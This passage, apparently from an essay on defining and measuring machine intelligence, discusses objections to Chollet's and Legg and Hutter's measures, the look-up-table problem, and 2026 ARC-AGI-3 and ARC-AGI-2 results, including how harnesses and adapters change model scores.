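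Chen's other objection is that learning curves can cross. Suppose one student reaches 90% accuracy after ten lessons and 99% after a hundred, while another needs twenty lessons for 90% and forty for 99%. The first learns more efficiently up to 90% and the second up to 99%. Chollet's formula can rank them because someone has to choose a skill level for each task, but a different choice can reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem with early and late rewards, because each environment determines how much they count.

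Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. If two people both expect rain and only one takes an umbrella, their predictions are equally good, but the one with the umbrella behaves more intelligently. Both abilities change as an agent learns, so a tester who adopts this definition still has to choose when to measure them.

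### Look-up tables and the line between design and training

Block's objection that a mere look-up table could behave intelligently applies to several of these standards. In the two-button example, the trained agent that can revise is equivalent to a table with three entries: press A first, press A again after a reward, and press B after a miss.

Legg and Hutter accept such tables, and Ng explicitly allows systems that rely on exhaustive enumeration. Neither position implies that every store of information is intelligent. Legg and Hutter discuss a 1921 definition by the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon that includes "knowledge possessed". They ask whether a library would then be intelligent, and answer that an agent must also be able to use its knowledge effectively. Unlike a library, the table acts on its entries.

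Chollet's approach better explains why the table seems unintelligent, because it counts the table's entries as built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter have a similar worry about giving machines IQ tests designed for people. A computer with separate algorithms for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies might get a respectable score but be almost useless at anything else.

To count the knowledge a system starts with against it, however, a tester has to decide when the system starts. Developing a language model involves designing the network, setting random initial weights, pretraining, further training on selected tasks, and giving it instructions at the beginning of a conversation. Each stage builds on the one before, and a tester could choose the end of any of them as the starting point. People have no obvious starting point either, since a newborn already has abilities that evolution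 produced.

The agent that learns during pretraining consists of the network and the training procedure, and perhaps also the engineers who choose the data and restart failed runs. The network with random weights is only part of this initial agent, because without a procedure for changing its weights, it is a poor policy that will never improve. The model that a user meets may no longer include the training procedure or the engineers, and may be able to adapt only within a conversation. In this case, the initial and trained agents differ in what they consist of as well as in what they know.

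The point from which to count an agent's experience is a convention, but some choices suit a given purpose better than others. Someone choosing a training method should count from before training, while someone choosing a finished model should count from when they begin to use it.

### Results on tests built on Chollet's definition

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, maintains successive versions of Chollet's test. The foundation's *Leaderboard* describes the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, as measures of passive fluid intelligence. In both, the solver sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a dynamic test. An agent enters a simple game without instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting.

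The scoring puts Chollet's emphasis on efficiency into practice. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best sets the standard. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1%. Internal reasoning does not count as action. At the launch, humans had solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37%.

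By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with an adapter. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

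Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results announced on December 4, which include similar differences for two newer models.

| Model | Standard harness | With an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the standard harness, at 81.2%. Constantin reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra's launch, so small differences deserve little weight, but the gaps in the table are large.

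In the formalism of policies, the harness and the model are parts of one agent, although the title of Constantin's article presents them as rival explanations. A harness that discards earlier reasoning gives the model less history to act on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) illustrates this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. When GPT-5.6 Sol could retain its reasoning, it solved all six levels. Its training was the same in both cases, so "the trained agent" does not fully describe what a tester has scored.

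Some harnesses do have the solution to a game built in. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game a handmade harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness resembles the agent that always presses A. An adapter that only preserves reasoning gives the agent no information about the particular game.

ARC-AGI-3 tests trained models on games that are meant to be new to them. The score counts the actions a model takes in a game but not the data it was trained on. Of the terms in Chollet's formula, the score therefore covers experience within the game but not built-in knowledge, which the test's designers try to limit by choosing games where earlier training is of little help. Astra's result is strong evidence that a trained model can learn unfamiliar games with fewer actions than people need, but it does not measure how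 efficiently the model acquired that ability.

Once a test is public, developers can also prepare for its general style. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Witness is a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules in an unusual way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though the test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

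Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC-AGI-3's organisers do not regard a near-perfect score on the benchmark as proof of general intelligence, because its closed, deterministic games lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 winning entry, by the Fields Model Initiative, used open-source AI and ran without internet access. The initiative's founder, Simon Frieder, says in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) that the decisive question is how efficiently an AI acquires skills for new tasks, not how many tasks it can solve after training.

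Another entry comes closer to testing an initial agent. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, higher than the previous year's winning score on the private tasks. A system can therefore solve some of these puzzles without pretrained weights. The gap between 35.69% and 91.25% does not measure the value of pretraining, because the two systems differ in design and the scores come from different sets of tasks.
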